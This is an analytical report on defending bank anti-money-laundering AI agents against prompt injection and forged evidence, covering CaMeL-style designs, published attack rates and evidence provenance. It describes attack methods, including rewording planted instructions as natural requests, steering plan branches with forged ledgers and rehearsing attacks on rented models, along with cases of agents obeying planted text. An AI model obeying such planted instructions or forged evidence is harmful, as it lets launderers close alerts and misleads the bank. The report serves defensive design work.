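Marking leaves the text in place and tries to make its origin obvious. The developer puts labels before and after all outside text and tells the model to treat anything between them as evidence only. Since an attacker could write a fake closing label, some systems use random labels or put an unusual symbol between all the words of the outside text. Others repeat the original task after the evidence, so that the bank's instructions are the last thing the model reads. These measures take little work to add and make crude attacks less likely to succeed. But the model can correctly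 identify a sentence as coming from a customer and still treat it as reasonable to act on.

Trained resistance changes the model itself. Developers give it many tasks with instructions planted in the material, then reward it for finishing the task and ignoring those instructions. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) note in *CODEL* that researchers usually regard this as the most reliable approach, because it doesn't depend on software around the model.

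Trained resistance is only as good as the attacks used in training, though. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attackers with ample resources defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

Yang and colleagues suggest a reason for failures of this sort. They took 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, and rewrote them by hand. They kept the attacker's goal, the position of the planted text and the tool to be misused, but replaced blunt orders with requests presented as a natural part of the work. In the new versions, the agent took several sensible steps before doing any harm. The table shows the share of the 48 attacks that succeeded.

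| Defence | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign (a trained model) | 6.2% | 20.8% |
| PIGuard (a separate filter) | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| TSGuard (a separate guard model) | 8.3% | 54.2% |

With so few attacks, the exact percentages could easily shift by ten points or so. But they rose for every defence, which suggests that these systems had partly learned what planted instructions usually look like, much as Lowd and Meek's filters had learned a word list. The rewritten attacks are also closer to what a bank should expect, because a request that leads to closing an alert can easily pass for part of the agent's work.

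Yang and colleagues propose running the spam arms race in the laboratory. An automated attacker searches for planted text that beats the current model, favouring attacks that take longest to become apparent. The model trains on those failures, and the cycle repeats. At each step the model gains 2 points for identifying and refusing the planted request and loses 8 for carrying it out. It also gains 1.2 for making progress on the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting the step, so that it can't become safe by giving up on the task. The method cut the share of successful attacks from 36.4% to 4.2% across the tests.

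This has a big advantage over retraining a spam filter, because the developer finds the failures before any criminal does. But it covers only the attacks that the automated attacker can generate. Yang and colleagues did not test it on bank investigations, where the harmful outcome is a wrong judgement rather than an obviously wrong action.

### How well current models resist

The large AI companies now train against automated attackers too, and their models have improved a great deal. Anthropic's 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5 gives results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The firm had run a public competition to find instructions that would make agents steal data, destroy it, compromise a system or move money without permission. The test uses 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they tended to work on several models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded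 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.0% against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most resistant non-Anthropic model was Muse Spark, at 16.5%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra on a larger set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, with OpenAI's safeguards switched on. This is less than a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's 27.0% on the same set. Astra's rate is about four times that of Opus 5 on the smaller set, but this doesn't show that Astra is four times as easy to attack, because the choice of set affects the results. Sol's rate on the smaller set was only 20.0%.

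The percentages for Opus 5 and Astra describe models that are already a few months old, and newer ones have appeared since. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for those two models, says that both resist planted instructions better than their predecessors did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November.

Rankings can also reverse from one test to another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, 3.77% of attacks through outside material succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against its sibling model Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna had the lowest rate in those tests but the highest on the Gray Swan test, at 43.9% within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol.

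The setting matters just as much. Claude Mythos 5 had one of the best Gray Swan scores, with an attack success rate of 2.6% within 15 attempts. But when Anthropic gave professional attackers ten attempts at each of 129 web-browsing tasks, 29.7% of their attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 without extra safeguards. The figure was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5, which had done worse than both other models on the Gray Swan test. A bank that relied on one of these tests could choose a model that did poorly on the other, and neither test involved reading customer files.

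With Anthropic's full safeguards switched on, no attack on Mythos 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 succeeded in any of the 129 tasks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its title on this result, but also cites OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. Even if attackers could break one task in a hundred, a test of 129 tasks would still have about a 27% chance of recording no successes. The safeguards combine the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. That classifier would protect a bank less, because the action a launderer wants, closing a case, is an ordinary one.

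The results for the probes alone are closer to what a bank would get from a text filter. In a coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 tasks. It broke Opus 5 at least once in 13 tasks without probes and in 4 with them. For Opus 4.8 the number fell from 23 to 15. For Mythos 5 it rose from 8 to 11, presumably by chance. The probes help, but an attacker given 200 attempts at each task could still break Opus 4.8 on more than a third of them.

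The attacker in that test had practised on earlier models, and its methods were then tried on the new ones. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself would probably do better. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Schneier (2026) considers it impossible to prevent prompt injection in general, but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

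### A thousand attempts

A single attempt at Opus 5 on the Gray Swan test succeeded 0.2% of the time. That sounds very safe, but criminals can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.002 and n = 1,000, this comes to 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

In practice, the attempts are unlikely to be independent. This can be checked against several published results that give rates for both one attempt and many. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, come from an earlier Gray Swan test described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

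| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

Repetition helped the attacker every time, but less than the formula predicts, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic's test of Opus 5 operating a computer is an extreme case. The automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks, 2,800 in all, and 0.54% of them succeeded. All of these roughly 15 successes were in the same task, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. If every task had been equally easy to attack, the attacker would have broken about nine of them.

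A bank therefore can't learn much about its own risk from an average rate. If its investigations resemble the 13 tasks in which the agent resisted the attacks, a thousand attempts could all fail, but if they resemble the one in which it didn't, a few dozen would probably be enough for one to succeed. The bank can find out only by having someone attack its own agent with the kind of files that agent reads.

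Other departures from independence favour the attacker. People learn from their failures, so the hundredth attempt may be much better than the first. Once a wording works, the launderer can reuse it on every account the same agent reviews.

A launderer has to find a way to make those attempts. Anthropic points out that its tests favour the attacker, since real attackers usually don't know how the target system works and risk detection each time they try. If a launderer plants an instruction in each of 200 accounts, and each has an independent 0.2% chance of working, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one works. Those odds would be disastrous if the aim were to steal a password, but one success is little use to a launderer who needs most of the 200 alerts closed. The other 199 files also now contain an instruction to the bank's AI, and if a human investigator notices one, the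 bank can search for the rest.

The launderer would do better to test wordings in private on a rented model, where trying a thousand might take an afternoon. These tests would be imperfect, because the launderer doesn't know the bank's instructions, its classifier or the layout of its files. A bank should therefore keep those details secret and avoid relying on a classifier that anybody can download and test.

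### Ignoring instructions but believing the evidence

Graham thought filters would eventually defeat spam because spammers can change almost everything except the sales pitch, and a filter can look for that. A planted instruction has a similar weakness because it has to ask the agent for something, even if it reads naturally. Developers can train a classifier or a model to notice requests from people with no authority to make them.

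A false fact contains no instruction for a filter to detect. A competently forged invoice has the same sort of words and numbers as a genuine one, so a classifier that judges the text cannot tell them apart.

The same models that resist planted instructions well are much easier to mislead with false claims. In the Gray Swan test, a single planted instruction worked 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8. In the shopping experiment by Bi and colleagues, a planted page led the same model to recommend an invented brand 30% to 52% of the time, depending on how the page presented the false claim. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% for instructions and 33% to 48% for false claims. Developers have trained their models much harder against wiring money to a thief than against recommending the wrong fitness tracker, which is a less serious error. This is a problem for banks because accepting a forged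 ledger is much more like recommending the wrong tracker.

Developers can't fix this by extending the same training. A model can safely learn to disregard instructions in a customer's documents, because the customer has no right to give them, but it has to weigh the facts in those documents to do its job.

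## Keeping evidence from directing the agent

Developers can instead assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and limit the damage when it does. Operating systems have long done something similar by giving the parts that handle untrusted input as few permissions as possible. For an investigative agent, the aim is to prevent anything a customer writes from determining the agent's next step.

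### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) presents CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind. CaMeL divides the agent's work between two models, a planner and a reader. The planner writes the whole plan as a short program, based on the user's request and a description of the available tools, without seeing the evidence. The reader receives the evidence, but it has no tools and can only return values in the format the plan specifies. Ordinary software runs the program.

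Suppose a bank asks such an agent whether Northstar's sales ledger accounts for its cash deposits on 4 May. A simplified plan might look like this:

```
deposits = get_cash_deposits("Northstar", "4 May")
ledger = get_customer_document("sales ledger")
sales = ask_reader("Total cash sales on 4 May?", ledger, answer=number)
if sales == total(deposits):
    recommend("close")
else:
    recommend("escalate")
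```

The program passes the ledger to the reader, which must return a number. If the ledger contains a hidden instruction to email the bank's customer list to a stranger, the reader may try to follow it, but it has no email tool, and a number can't pass the instruction on. The instruction can't add a step to the plan either, because the planner wrote the whole plan before any model read the ledger.

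An attacker who can't change an agent's steps may still change the values those steps use. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the two-model design he proposed in 2023 had this flaw. In one example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes replaces the address, and the agent follows its plan but sends the document to the wrong address.

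CaMeL therefore attaches a record to every value, listing where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before the program uses a tool, the software applies the operator's rules to these records and allows or denies the action. In Bob's case, a rule might allow emails to known addresses and require the user's approval for any other.

Somebody has to write and maintain these rules. Willison also worries that people who must approve too many actions will start saying yes to everything, which seems a real danger for an analyst with a long queue of alerts.

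### The cost in completed tasks

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL and other defences against an automated attacker in *AutoDojo*. The attacker had six rounds to improve each planted text, with only each version's success rate as feedback. In 16 banking tasks, such as paying a bill or checking an account for suspicious transactions, no attack succeeded against CaMeL with any of five models. But with CaMeL, the agents completed fewer tasks when there was no attack. The table shows how many of the 16 tasks each of four models completed without an attack.

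| Model | No defence | CaMeL | ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 15 | 6 | 13 |

ROPE, a newer design from some of the same researchers, allows a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if it traces back to the user. It also stopped every banking attack on these four models, with a smaller drop in performance. In a set of workplace messaging tasks, however, 11.4% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded. Differences of one or two tasks mean little in such a small test, but DeepSeek's fall from 15 tasks to 6 under CaMeL is too large to dismiss.

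In the travel tasks, however, about 5% of attacks on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded despite CaMeL, presumably because text in a hotel review can change a recommendation without changing the agent's plan.

CaMeL seems to reduce stronger models' performance less. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents 112 tasks involving industrial equipment. CaMeL cut the share of tasks they completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the planner committed to a plan before seeing any data.

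In some less obvious failures, an agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, and the plan continued as normal. A bank's agent could clear May's deposits after looking at April's transactions.

### What later designs improved

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a gap in CaMeL's protection when several agents work together. They asked a team of agents to summarise job applications and send the summary to a colleague. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send a copy to an outside address. The coordinating agent included the summary, with the planted text, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and planned an extra email, even though every agent was running CaMeL.

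An investigation system that divides its work among specialists, as Co-Investigator does, would have the same weakness if one agent wrote another's instructions from what it had read. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed it by sending instructions and evidence through separate channels, with software that keeps anything derived from evidence out of the instructions. Across 949 attacks on each model, the average success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with separate channels. The extra protection lowered the completion rate for equipment tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

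CaMeLoT adds a check on the whole plan before the agent uses any tool. CaMeL applies its rules one action at a time, so it may discover a forbidden step only after hours of work, and it has no natural way to express a rule about what must happen by the end. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a map of every path it could take, then use established software to test rules against that map. A bank could require, for example, that the agent never closes an alert before searching for adverse media:

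A[¬close U search]

Here A means "on every path", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". If some path breaks the rule, the software returns that path and the planner tries to repair the plan. This check would stop a planner from skipping the search, but it would not detect a search that ran and found nothing because of a hyphen before the surname.

Other designs give the agent more freedom. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the reader send information back to the model that chooses the actions, but only as numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a fixed list. Their shopping agent, for instance, never receives the text of a customer review, only two scores from 0 to 10 for how favourable and how relevant it is. This lets the agent reassess a product as new scores arrive, without exposing it to instructions hidden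 in the reviews.

In *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a main agent sends out workers that read the evidence and return only values in a set format. Keeping raw evidence out of the main agent's memory helps because the agent rereads that memory at every step. In four-step tasks without any defence, attackers' instructions that first appeared in step one succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 5.9% for those that first appeared in step three. On the AgentDojo test, 0.78% of attacks succeeded against AGENTSYS. When there was no attack, agents completed 64.4% of tasks with AGENTSYS and 63.5% with no defence.

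### Checking the Northstar assessment

OpenAI's Northstar example uses a simpler form of separation. The model reads the customer profile and transactions directly, including any words the customer chose. But its three tools can't change anything, and ordinary code checks its answer.

The code adds up the three deposits and compares the wire with the total:

9,200 + 9,500 + 9,800 = 28,500

28,200 / 28,500 = 98.9%

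The code reports possible structuring if there are at least three cash deposits on the same day, each of $9,000 or more but under $10,000. It reports rapid movement if a wire later that day takes out at least 90% of their total. The model must then fill in a form with exactly these findings, transactions and figures, or the code rejects its assessment. In one of OpenAI's tests, the code rejects an assessment that cites the real deposits but gives their total as $50,000.

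The form also limits what the model can decide. The field that authorises drafting a suspicious activity report accepts only "false", and the filing decision can only be "not determined". A person must approve the assessment before a second agent can draft anything, and neither agent can file a report. If that person rejects the assessment, the rejection stays on record and any revised version needs a new review.

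If Northstar had planted instructions in its business description and the model had followed them, the result would have depended on what those instructions were.

| Aim of the planted text | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Change the cash total or leave out a deposit | Rejects the assessment |
| Leave out the structuring finding | Rejects the assessment |
| Let the model approve its own work | Rejects the assessment |
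| Recommend routine review instead of escalation | Accepts it |
| Describe the cash as ordinary takings in the summary | Accepts it |
| Replace the warning about the unverified source of the cash with a trivial one | Accepts it |

The model can recommend routine review, enhanced review or escalation, and the code never compares that choice with the findings. A launderer could therefore get the recommendation they want even when every figure in the assessment is correct. OpenAI acknowledges that its code can't check every free-text statement, and leaves the rest to a qualified reviewer. That works if a reviewer sees every case, but if a bank sent only escalated cases to a person, nobody would look at a case the launderer had kept from being escalated.

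The bank could add a rule that forces escalation whenever the code reports both findings. That would close the gap, but it would also send every such alert to a person, including the false alarms the bank had hoped the agent would clear. A launderer who knows the rules can also avoid them easily. If Northstar had waited until the next morning to send the wire, the code would not have reported rapid movement.

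By default, the example uses a ready-made assessment instead of calling a model. It therefore shows what the checks do, but not how often planted text would sway a model.

### Unit21's fixed pipeline

Unit21's commercial system also gives the model little to control. According to Perelman, ordinary code collects the data, calculates totals and passes a selection to the model. The model doesn't write database queries, choose which outside services to call or decide how to search. A planted instruction to open another customer's file would fail because the model can't open it.

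Doyensec's testers pointed out that planted text could in theory reach the model as an instruction, but none of their prompt injections worked end to end. That is encouraging, since few vendors have published any such test of an AML agent. But Perelman doesn't say how many attempts the testers made or whether they tried to sway a recommendation as well as misuse a tool. Limits on tools would do little to stop someone from using persuasive planted text to soften the agent's conclusion.

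The search flaw that hid adverse media was in the ordinary code that gathered the evidence. Moving work from the model to fixed code removes many opportunities for prompt injection, but the code still needs protection against older attacks that use special characters.

### False values of the right type

The CaMeL plan for Northstar allows for closure if the cash sales in the ledger match the deposits. Northstar forged the ledger to match, with cash sales of $28,500. The reader correctly reports that number, and the program recommends closure without any part of the system malfunctioning.

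Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, then attacked their own design. In one attack, they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. The attacker added nothing to the plan and only showed the agent something false at the right moment. Jacob and colleagues likewise don't intend their design to stop false inputs.

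A planted instruction can also produce a false value. Suppose the ledger correctly shows $20,000 of cash sales, but hidden text instructs the reader to answer 28,500. The reader has no tools to misuse, but it can still return the wrong number. That may be all a launderer needs, even though it may be useless to a thief who wants the agent to send money or data.

CaMeL's source records offer some protection here. A bank could use them to bar the agent from closing an alert when the decision depends on a document from the customer. An analyst could still consult Northstar's ledger, but the agent couldn't rely on it to close the case. However, a person would have to handle every alert that needs the customer's explanation, and those are common.

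Such a rule also needs accurate records, and CaMeL's software can fail to record a dependency. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a flaw that other researchers found in how it handles branches. Suppose the plan initially sets the recommendation to "close" and changes it to "escalate" only if the figures differ. If a forged ledger makes the figures match, the recommendation stays "close". The software may still record it as trusted because the word came from the trusted planner, even though the forgery determined the outcome.

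Even accurate records of where information came from can't separate true from false statements in the same document. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bill that contains both the real payee's account and a request to pay an extra fee to an attacker. Both account numbers come from the same source, and the agent would use the same tool to pay either. SIEVE first checks each action with ordinary code, then scores the unclear ones, giving 70% of the weight to a model's opinion of whether the action is necessary. Depending on the score, the system approves the action, blocks it or asks the user.

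Only 0.34% of attacks on SIEVE succeeded in AgentDojo, where the user has usually specified the action. The rate was 5.94% in AgentLure, where the agent must work out the right action from the evidence and many attacks pose as evidence. The tests used different models, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but AgentLure is much more like an investigation.

### Following unexpected leads

Investigators often don't know what they need until they have read the file. For example, a contract might name a director who also controls another of the bank's customers. A good analyst would look up that director, but an agent with a fixed plan can do so only if the plan allows for it. *Twin Agent* (2026) raises the same objection to fixed plans for long tasks such as software engineering, where agents have to keep revising their approach.

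The freedom to follow leads also makes an agent easier to direct. In Ma and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o-mini without a defence, a standard attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user had specified the task fully. The success rate rose to 63.9% when the agent had to find some details in outside material, and to 87.5% when it had to rely on that material to decide what to do.

Supporters of fixed plans can reply that routine alerts rarely need this freedom. A first-line review is short and checks much the same things each time. Foerster and colleagues found that even work on a computer screen, which looks unpredictable, is regular enough to plan for. Their plans had about 40 branches on average, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. But their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the separation, which is a large loss. No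 published test appears to have measured the loss on money-laundering alerts.

The reply is probably right for the simplest alerts, such as a large deposit that the bank's own records show came from a house sale. It is weaker for cases with many counterparties. The models in Bretton's test did worst on those cases, and a launderer can add counterparties to any case.

A bank could use a fixed plan for first-line reviews and pass a case to a person whenever the evidence raises a question that the plan doesn't cover. The reader would need a way to report such a question, for example by choosing "something else needs checking" from its list of answers, and the plan must then escalate the case. Without that option, the reader would extract only a date, an amount and a company name from the contract that names the director, and the program could close the alert without anyone learning about the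 director.

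## Checking where evidence comes from

An agent built like CaMeL can track which figures came from Northstar's sales ledger, but it can't determine who wrote the ledger or whether anyone changed the figures before Northstar uploaded it. To check those things, the bank needs provenance, meaning checkable information about who produced a piece of evidence and whether anyone has altered it.

Provenance can't show that evidence is true. Suppose Northstar's British supplier signs an invoice with a secret cryptographic key. The bank can then be confident that somebody with that key issued the invoice and that nobody has changed the amount since. But the supplier may belong to the launderer and may never have shipped any goods. Checking provenance is still worthwhile because it can make evidence of innocence much harder for a guilty customer to obtain than for an innocent one.

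### How much a favourable profile is worth

The weight of a piece of evidence depends on how much more often innocent people have it than guilty people do:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | innocent) / P(evidence | guilty)

The bank multiplies the odds of innocence by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same and the evidence is worthless.

In an invented example, a bank has 1,000 alerts, 900 about innocent customers and 100 about guilty ones. A favourable web profile turns up for 60% of the innocent customers (540 people) and 10% of the guilty ones (10 people). Such a profile is therefore six times as common among innocent customers (0.6/0.1 = 6), so finding one raises the odds of innocence from 9:1 to 54:1. Fewer than 2% of the customers with a favourable profile are guilty, so an agent would be right to treat the profile as evidence of innocence.

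Launderers then learn that agents look for such profiles, and half of the guilty customers without a good profile buy one from a reputation firm. Now 55 of the 100 guilty customers have one, and the ratio falls to 0.6/0.55, or about 1.1. About 9% of customers with a good profile are guilty, compared with 10% of all customers under investigation, so the profile is now almost useless to the bank as evidence.

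A better model wouldn't solve this, because a bought profile can be just as convincing as an earned one. A bank that had measured the ratio on old cases would still believe it was six.

Evidence that is hard to forge remains informative because the share of guilty customers who have it stays close to 10%. That share won't fall to zero, since some launderers run real businesses with genuine records. The useful test of a provenance check is therefore how many guilty customers could pass it once they knew about it. Email providers, banks and company registers have introduced such checks, and people with something to hide have had time to respond.

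### Spammers with valid credentials

Email originally let senders put any address in the "From" line. Engineers have since added three checks, all of which use the Domain Name System (DNS), a public directory where the owner of an internet domain, such as example.com, can publish technical details.

- Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner lists the servers that may send mail for the domain. The receiving server checks whether a message came from one of them.
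- Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server adds a digital signature. The receiving server gets the domain's public key from the DNS and uses it to confirm that the domain signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts.
- DMARC compares the domain that passed SPF or DKIM with the one in the "From" line. Herr and Levine, in *RFC 9989*, the current specification, explain that owners can also publish a preference for how recipients handle messages that fail.

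DMARC was needed because SPF checks a return address that readers rarely see. A spammer could pass SPF with their own domain while the "From" line showed a bank's. IETF's *DMARCbis* (2024), a draft of the current standard, acknowledges that DMARC protects only the exact domain. A fraudster can still register a domain that differs from the bank's by one letter, set up all three checks for it and pass them.

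Spammers adopted SPF early, because all it took was a DNS entry for a domain they owned. The security company CipherTrust checked about two million messages that its customers received between May and July 2004. According to LinuxSecurity, only about 5% came from domains with a valid SPF record, and slightly more of those were spam than legitimate mail. The network engineer Bortzmeyer (2004), in *Spammers Skirt IP Authentication Attempts*, called the study very weak and found few SPF records among his own spam. But a study the following year found that 84% of messages using SPF were spam, according to Techdirt's *Spammers Continue To Be The Biggest (By Far) Supporters Of Email Authentication*. Most email was spam by then, so passing an SPF check was little or no evidence that a message was legitimate.

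The checks turned out to be useful in a different way, because a spammer who passes them identifies a domain that sends spam, and recipients can remember it. eWeek argued at the time that spammers who authenticated their mail were "playing right into our hands".

Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen's *The War Against Spam* describes how Google counted the spam and legitimate mail that Gmail received from each source, using its own classifiers and the buttons users click to report mistakes. Google turned these counts into a reputation score and sent mail from the worst sources straight to the spam folder. This can't work well without authentication, because a spammer could otherwise forge a good sender's address and benefit from its reputation.

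Spammers then moved to free email services with good reputations, opening thousands of accounts whose outgoing mail passed SPF and DKIM. The services required new users to solve a visual puzzle to prove they were human, so spammers passed the puzzles to people, some of whom were paid and others who didn't know what they were helping with. Taylor and colleagues found these accounts harder to judge than incoming mail, because the service sending a message often doesn't learn whether the recipient considered it spam.

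Google reports in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 75% after it began to require some form of authentication. It introduced stricter rules in February 2024 for anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Google counted 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Both figures show large drops, but they measure unauthenticated mail rather than spam, so a spammer who sets up authentication is no longer counted.

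A bank could use verified names much as Gmail uses domains. Suppose twelve import companies in a laundering network each send in a letter from a different invented supplier, so nothing connects the twelve files. If suppliers have to prove who they are, the launderer must find twelve real ones or use the same one repeatedly. An investigator who exposes one false letter can search for every other file that relied on that supplier. However, the bank will expose false letters far less often than Gmail's users report spam, so its reputation scores would be based on much less evidence.

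### Banks that removed the names

Spammers lied about who they were, but in international payments some banks removed identifying details from payment messages on their customers' behalf. A foreign bank sending dollars usually needs a US bank to pass the money along, and the US bank checks the names in the payment message against lists of sanctioned people and companies.

Lloyds TSB, a British bank, got round these filters from as early as 1995 until January 2007. The Department of Justice's *Lloyds TSB Bank Plc Agrees to Forfeit $350 Million* (2009) describes how the bank removed customers' names, bank names and addresses from messages about payments for clients in Iran, Sudan and other countries. Staff called this "repairing" or "stripping". More than $350 million passed through US banks that might otherwise have stopped it.

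The French bank BNP Paribas did this on a much larger scale. It pleaded guilty in 2014 and agreed to forfeit more than $8.8 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Violate U.S. Economic Sanctions*. In 2006, after US banks blocked some of its payments for Cuban clients, BNP removed the references to Cuba and resent the payments as a lump sum. It also routed Sudanese payments through a network of "satellite banks" that hid who was involved.

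Banks could hide customers' names from intermediary banks without deleting anything, because one common type of payment used two messages. The payer's bank sent one, with the names, directly to the payee's bank. It sent the other, known as an MT 202, through intermediary banks to move the money, without the names. This arrangement had legitimate uses, such as avoiding delays between time zones. But the Basel Committee's *Due diligence and transparency regarding cover payment messages* (2009), guidance from an international group of banking supervisors, warned that somebody could choose it to conceal who was paying whom.

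SWIFT, the network that carries these messages, scheduled a new format, the MT 202 COV, for 21 November 2009. The format has mandatory fields for the payer and payee, and the network rejects a message that leaves them blank.

A mandatory field ensures that a message contains a name, but not that the name is correct. BNP Paribas kept processing payments connected to Iran into 2012, including payments for a Dubai oil company that was effectively a front for an Iranian one. A message that correctly named the Dubai company would have passed the new format's checks. The format probably still made concealment riskier, because a bank that enters a false name leaves a false statement in its own records and in other banks'.

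The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets AML standards, has since gone further by revising Recommendation 16, which covers the information that must accompany a payment (FATF, 2025). The revision standardises the details required for cross-border payments above 1,000 dollars or euros between individuals. These details must include a name, address and date of birth. The changes take effect by the end of 2030.

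An investigative agent would benefit most from knowing who checked each part of the message. FATF's *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation*, from June 2026, divides these checks roughly as follows for cross-border payments above the threshold.

| Part of the message | Who provides it | Who has to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Payer's name and address | The payer | The payer's bank |
| Payee's name | The payer | The payee's bank, which compares it with the name on the account |
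| Payment reference | The payer | Nobody |

Intermediary banks must pass on the required information unaltered. The draft also calls for each item to have its own field, as far as possible, instead of sharing a single block of text. Software could then show the agent which name the payer's bank had verified and which the payer had typed.

Domestic payments can carry less information. An account number or transaction reference is enough if the bank can supply the remaining details within three business days. An agent that reviews an alert in minutes may therefore have to wait for those details or decide without them.

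Some of the checks may also be weaker than they look. FATF (2026) asked banks how feasible it is to verify a payer's address from independent sources, which suggests that FATF isn't sure it can be done reliably. Checking that a name matches the account is more established. UK banks do this over two million times a day, usually before the payer sends the money. The check catches a fraudster who gives a false name for the account, but not one who uses a money mule's account and gives the mule's name, because that name matches.

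### Companies House and its directors

For most of its history Companies House, the UK's company register, accepted what people filed without checking whether it was true. In 2013 the businessman Kevin Brewer registered a company and listed Vince Cable, then the minister responsible for the register, as a director without Cable's knowledge. Brewer said he wanted to expose how easy it was. A court fined him in 2018 for this and a similar filing, while large numbers of other false entries went unpunished. An AI agent that looked up a British company could therefore find an official record no more reliable than the company's own website.

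Companies House gained powers to question and reject filings in March 2024. Since 18 November 2025, a company's directors must verify their identities before anyone can set it up. People with significant control, such as those who own more than 25% of the shares, must also verify. According to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), one aim is to hinder criminals who run companies under invented or stolen names. Most people verify online with photo identification, such as a passport, or through an authorised firm.

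Existing directors had up to a year to comply with identity verification, and many waited until late in that period. By the end of June 2026, only 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had confirmed a verified identity to the register, according to official figures cited in *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026). By 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements due with their annual statement, and a further 11.4% were on a path to compliance or enforcement, according to *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026).

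Companies House reports in *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) that identity verification led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses. In *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026), the Insolvency Service announced its first prosecutions over the new rules in September.

These results show that the register is more accurate, but not how many criminals it has stopped. Most of the corrections could be to old addresses and misspelt names. A better measure would be how many of the companies that banks later linked to laundering had verified directors, but nobody appears to have published that figure.

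An unverified director may be invented, since real directors can verify their identity in minutes and invented ones can't do it at all. Not verifying should become stronger evidence of this as honest latecomers catch up. Companies House plans to mark missed deadlines on the public register, where an AI agent could read them.

Launderers still have some ways around the check. *Notice served on bogus directors as Companies House changes come into force* explains that it doesn't yet cover limited partnerships or companies that act as directors of other companies. People who only file documents won't have to verify their identity before the end of 2027, according to the accountancy firm PKF Francis Clark (2026). Verification also covers only a person's identity, not what the company does, so a verified director can still register a home goods wholesaler that has never sold anything.

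### Evidence that an agent could check now

It is often safest to ignore the customer's copy of a document and get the information from whoever issued it. A US lender, for example, can get a borrower's tax records directly from the Internal Revenue Service with the borrower's consent. In the UK, customers can authorise their bank to send their transactions electronically to another firm. An agent can query a company register instead of reading a certificate the customer uploaded.

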